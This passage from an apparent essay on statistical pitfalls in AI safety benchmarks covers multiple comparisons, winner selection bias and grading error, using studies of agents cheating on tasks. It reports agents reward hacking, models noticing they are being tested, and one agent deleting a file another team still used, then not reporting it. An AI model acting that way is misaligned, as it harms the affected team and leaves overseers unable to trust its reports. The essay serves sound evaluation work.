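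Longer tasks are harder to grade. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test by Meta researchers in which AI judges had to find the exact commands that an agent used to cheat. The 169 transcripts averaged 264 commands each, typically only one of which was cheating. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cheating with false alarms. All but one of the others scored below 53, because they either flagged many innocent commands or missed much of the cheating. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run contains any cheating, so these scores probably overstate the errors in an ordinary cheating rate.

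Another approach is to build the detector into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in terminal and coding tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one. Detecting the planted exploits therefore doesn't depend on an unreliable judge. An agent that tends to cheat in other ways could still go unnoticed, and this error would again differ by model.

### Many comparisons and the choice of a winner

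With 20 models there are 190 pairs. If all the models were equally safe and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, 9.5 pairs would differ significantly on average. The Bonferroni correction requires a difference of about 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96.

The UK AI Security Institute's results show how much this can matter with only five models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often each model cheated in 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If all the runs were independent, three of the ten pairs would differ significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, but only GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would still differ significantly after it. Many runs probably repeat the same tasks, so the margin of error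 for new tasks should be even wider.

Picking the model with the best score also biases that score. Suppose 20 models all have the baseline's chances of compliance in the noisy pool, so that each has a true rate of 30% and a standard error of 1.4 points from generation noise. The lowest of the 20 measured rates would average about 27.4%, even though a rerun of the same model would average 30%. Scoring the selected model again on fresh runs removes this bias for the fixed pool, but a claim about other prompts also requires new prompts.

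Reporting a range of ranks is often more informative than naming a winner. On the leaderboard by Zhou and colleagues, the 95% intervals for rank covered two to four places for every model but one.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The tracker's reward-hacking results illustrate most of these problems. The published rates include 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal adds 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

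The 25 scenarios belong to 11 environments, and each variant ran five times. Some scenarios probably have more than one variant, because one variant per scenario would give 125 runs per model, and 1.1% is not a multiple of 1/125. With 125 runs, Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheating run.

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. For a claim about new scenarios, a standard error of that size would fit a model that cheats in 20% of runs in five of the scenarios and never in the other twenty. If all the cheating happened in one scenario, the standard error would be about 4 points. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble one another. If the correlation within environments were 0.5, accounting for clustering would make the interval at least a quarter wider than one that ignored it.

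The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain. If Astra cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, its standard error would be 0.8 points. If its failures were also unrelated to those of Opus 5.5, the 3.3-point gap between the two would have a standard error of about 1.9 points and would not be significant, even before correcting for 190 comparisons. The gap of nearly 59 points between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash has a standard error of at most about 12 points, so it would pass the corrected threshold. Faisal's judgement that the intervals are wide but the pattern is clear seems right for the broad groups, but not for neighbouring ranks.

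The remaining doubts are about bias. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which protects well against models being trained on them but not against models recognizing that they are being tested. Grading errors matter most at the top of the table. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that truly cheats in 0.8% of runs would score about 1.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a record of grading errors for each model would make the results more convincing. It would also help to know which models the researchers tried the scenarios on while writing them.

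### Performance on the benchmark and a cleaner comparison

Defenders of shared benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that a paired comparison describes how the models performed on the benchmark. Wang compares it to two students taking the same exam. A 10-point lead means more than it would if they had taken different years' exams, because neither student had easier questions. A company choosing between two finished products can compare them as sold, on tasks like its own. It doesn't need to know whether the weights or the system prompt made one of them safer.

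This reply is sound for descriptive claims about the benchmark, provided the outcomes are complete and the grading is equally accurate for both models. It doesn't support the claim that one developer's training methods work better, or that the ranking will hold with other prompts and settings.

Comparing one model with and without an intervention supports a causal claim much better than comparing different models. The weights, scaffold, token limit and dates can all be the same, so the intervention is the only planned difference. Contamination from training is also the same for both variants, although it can leave the intervention less room to improve the score.

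Some of the problems remain. If the red team chose prompts because the baseline failed on them, the comparison still favours the intervention. A filter can cause extra timeouts, and a safety instruction can change the style of the answers in ways that affect the grader's scores. The instruction might also make the model more likely to treat the prompts as a test.

Even a small change of wording alters a prompt's length and phrasing as well as its meaning. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, which was not significantly different. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style. Against the paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance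 would produce at the 5% level.

An average effect is less vulnerable to this than a count of changed answers because changes in opposite directions cancel. In the running example, the intervention changes the outcome on 100 of the 400 prompts, but the net fall is 60. An evaluator testing a safety instruction can still add a third variant with an irrelevant instruction of the same length. If compliance is 30% with no instruction, 27% with the irrelevant one and 15% with the safety instruction, then 12 of the 15 percentage points of the reduction come from the safety instruction's content.
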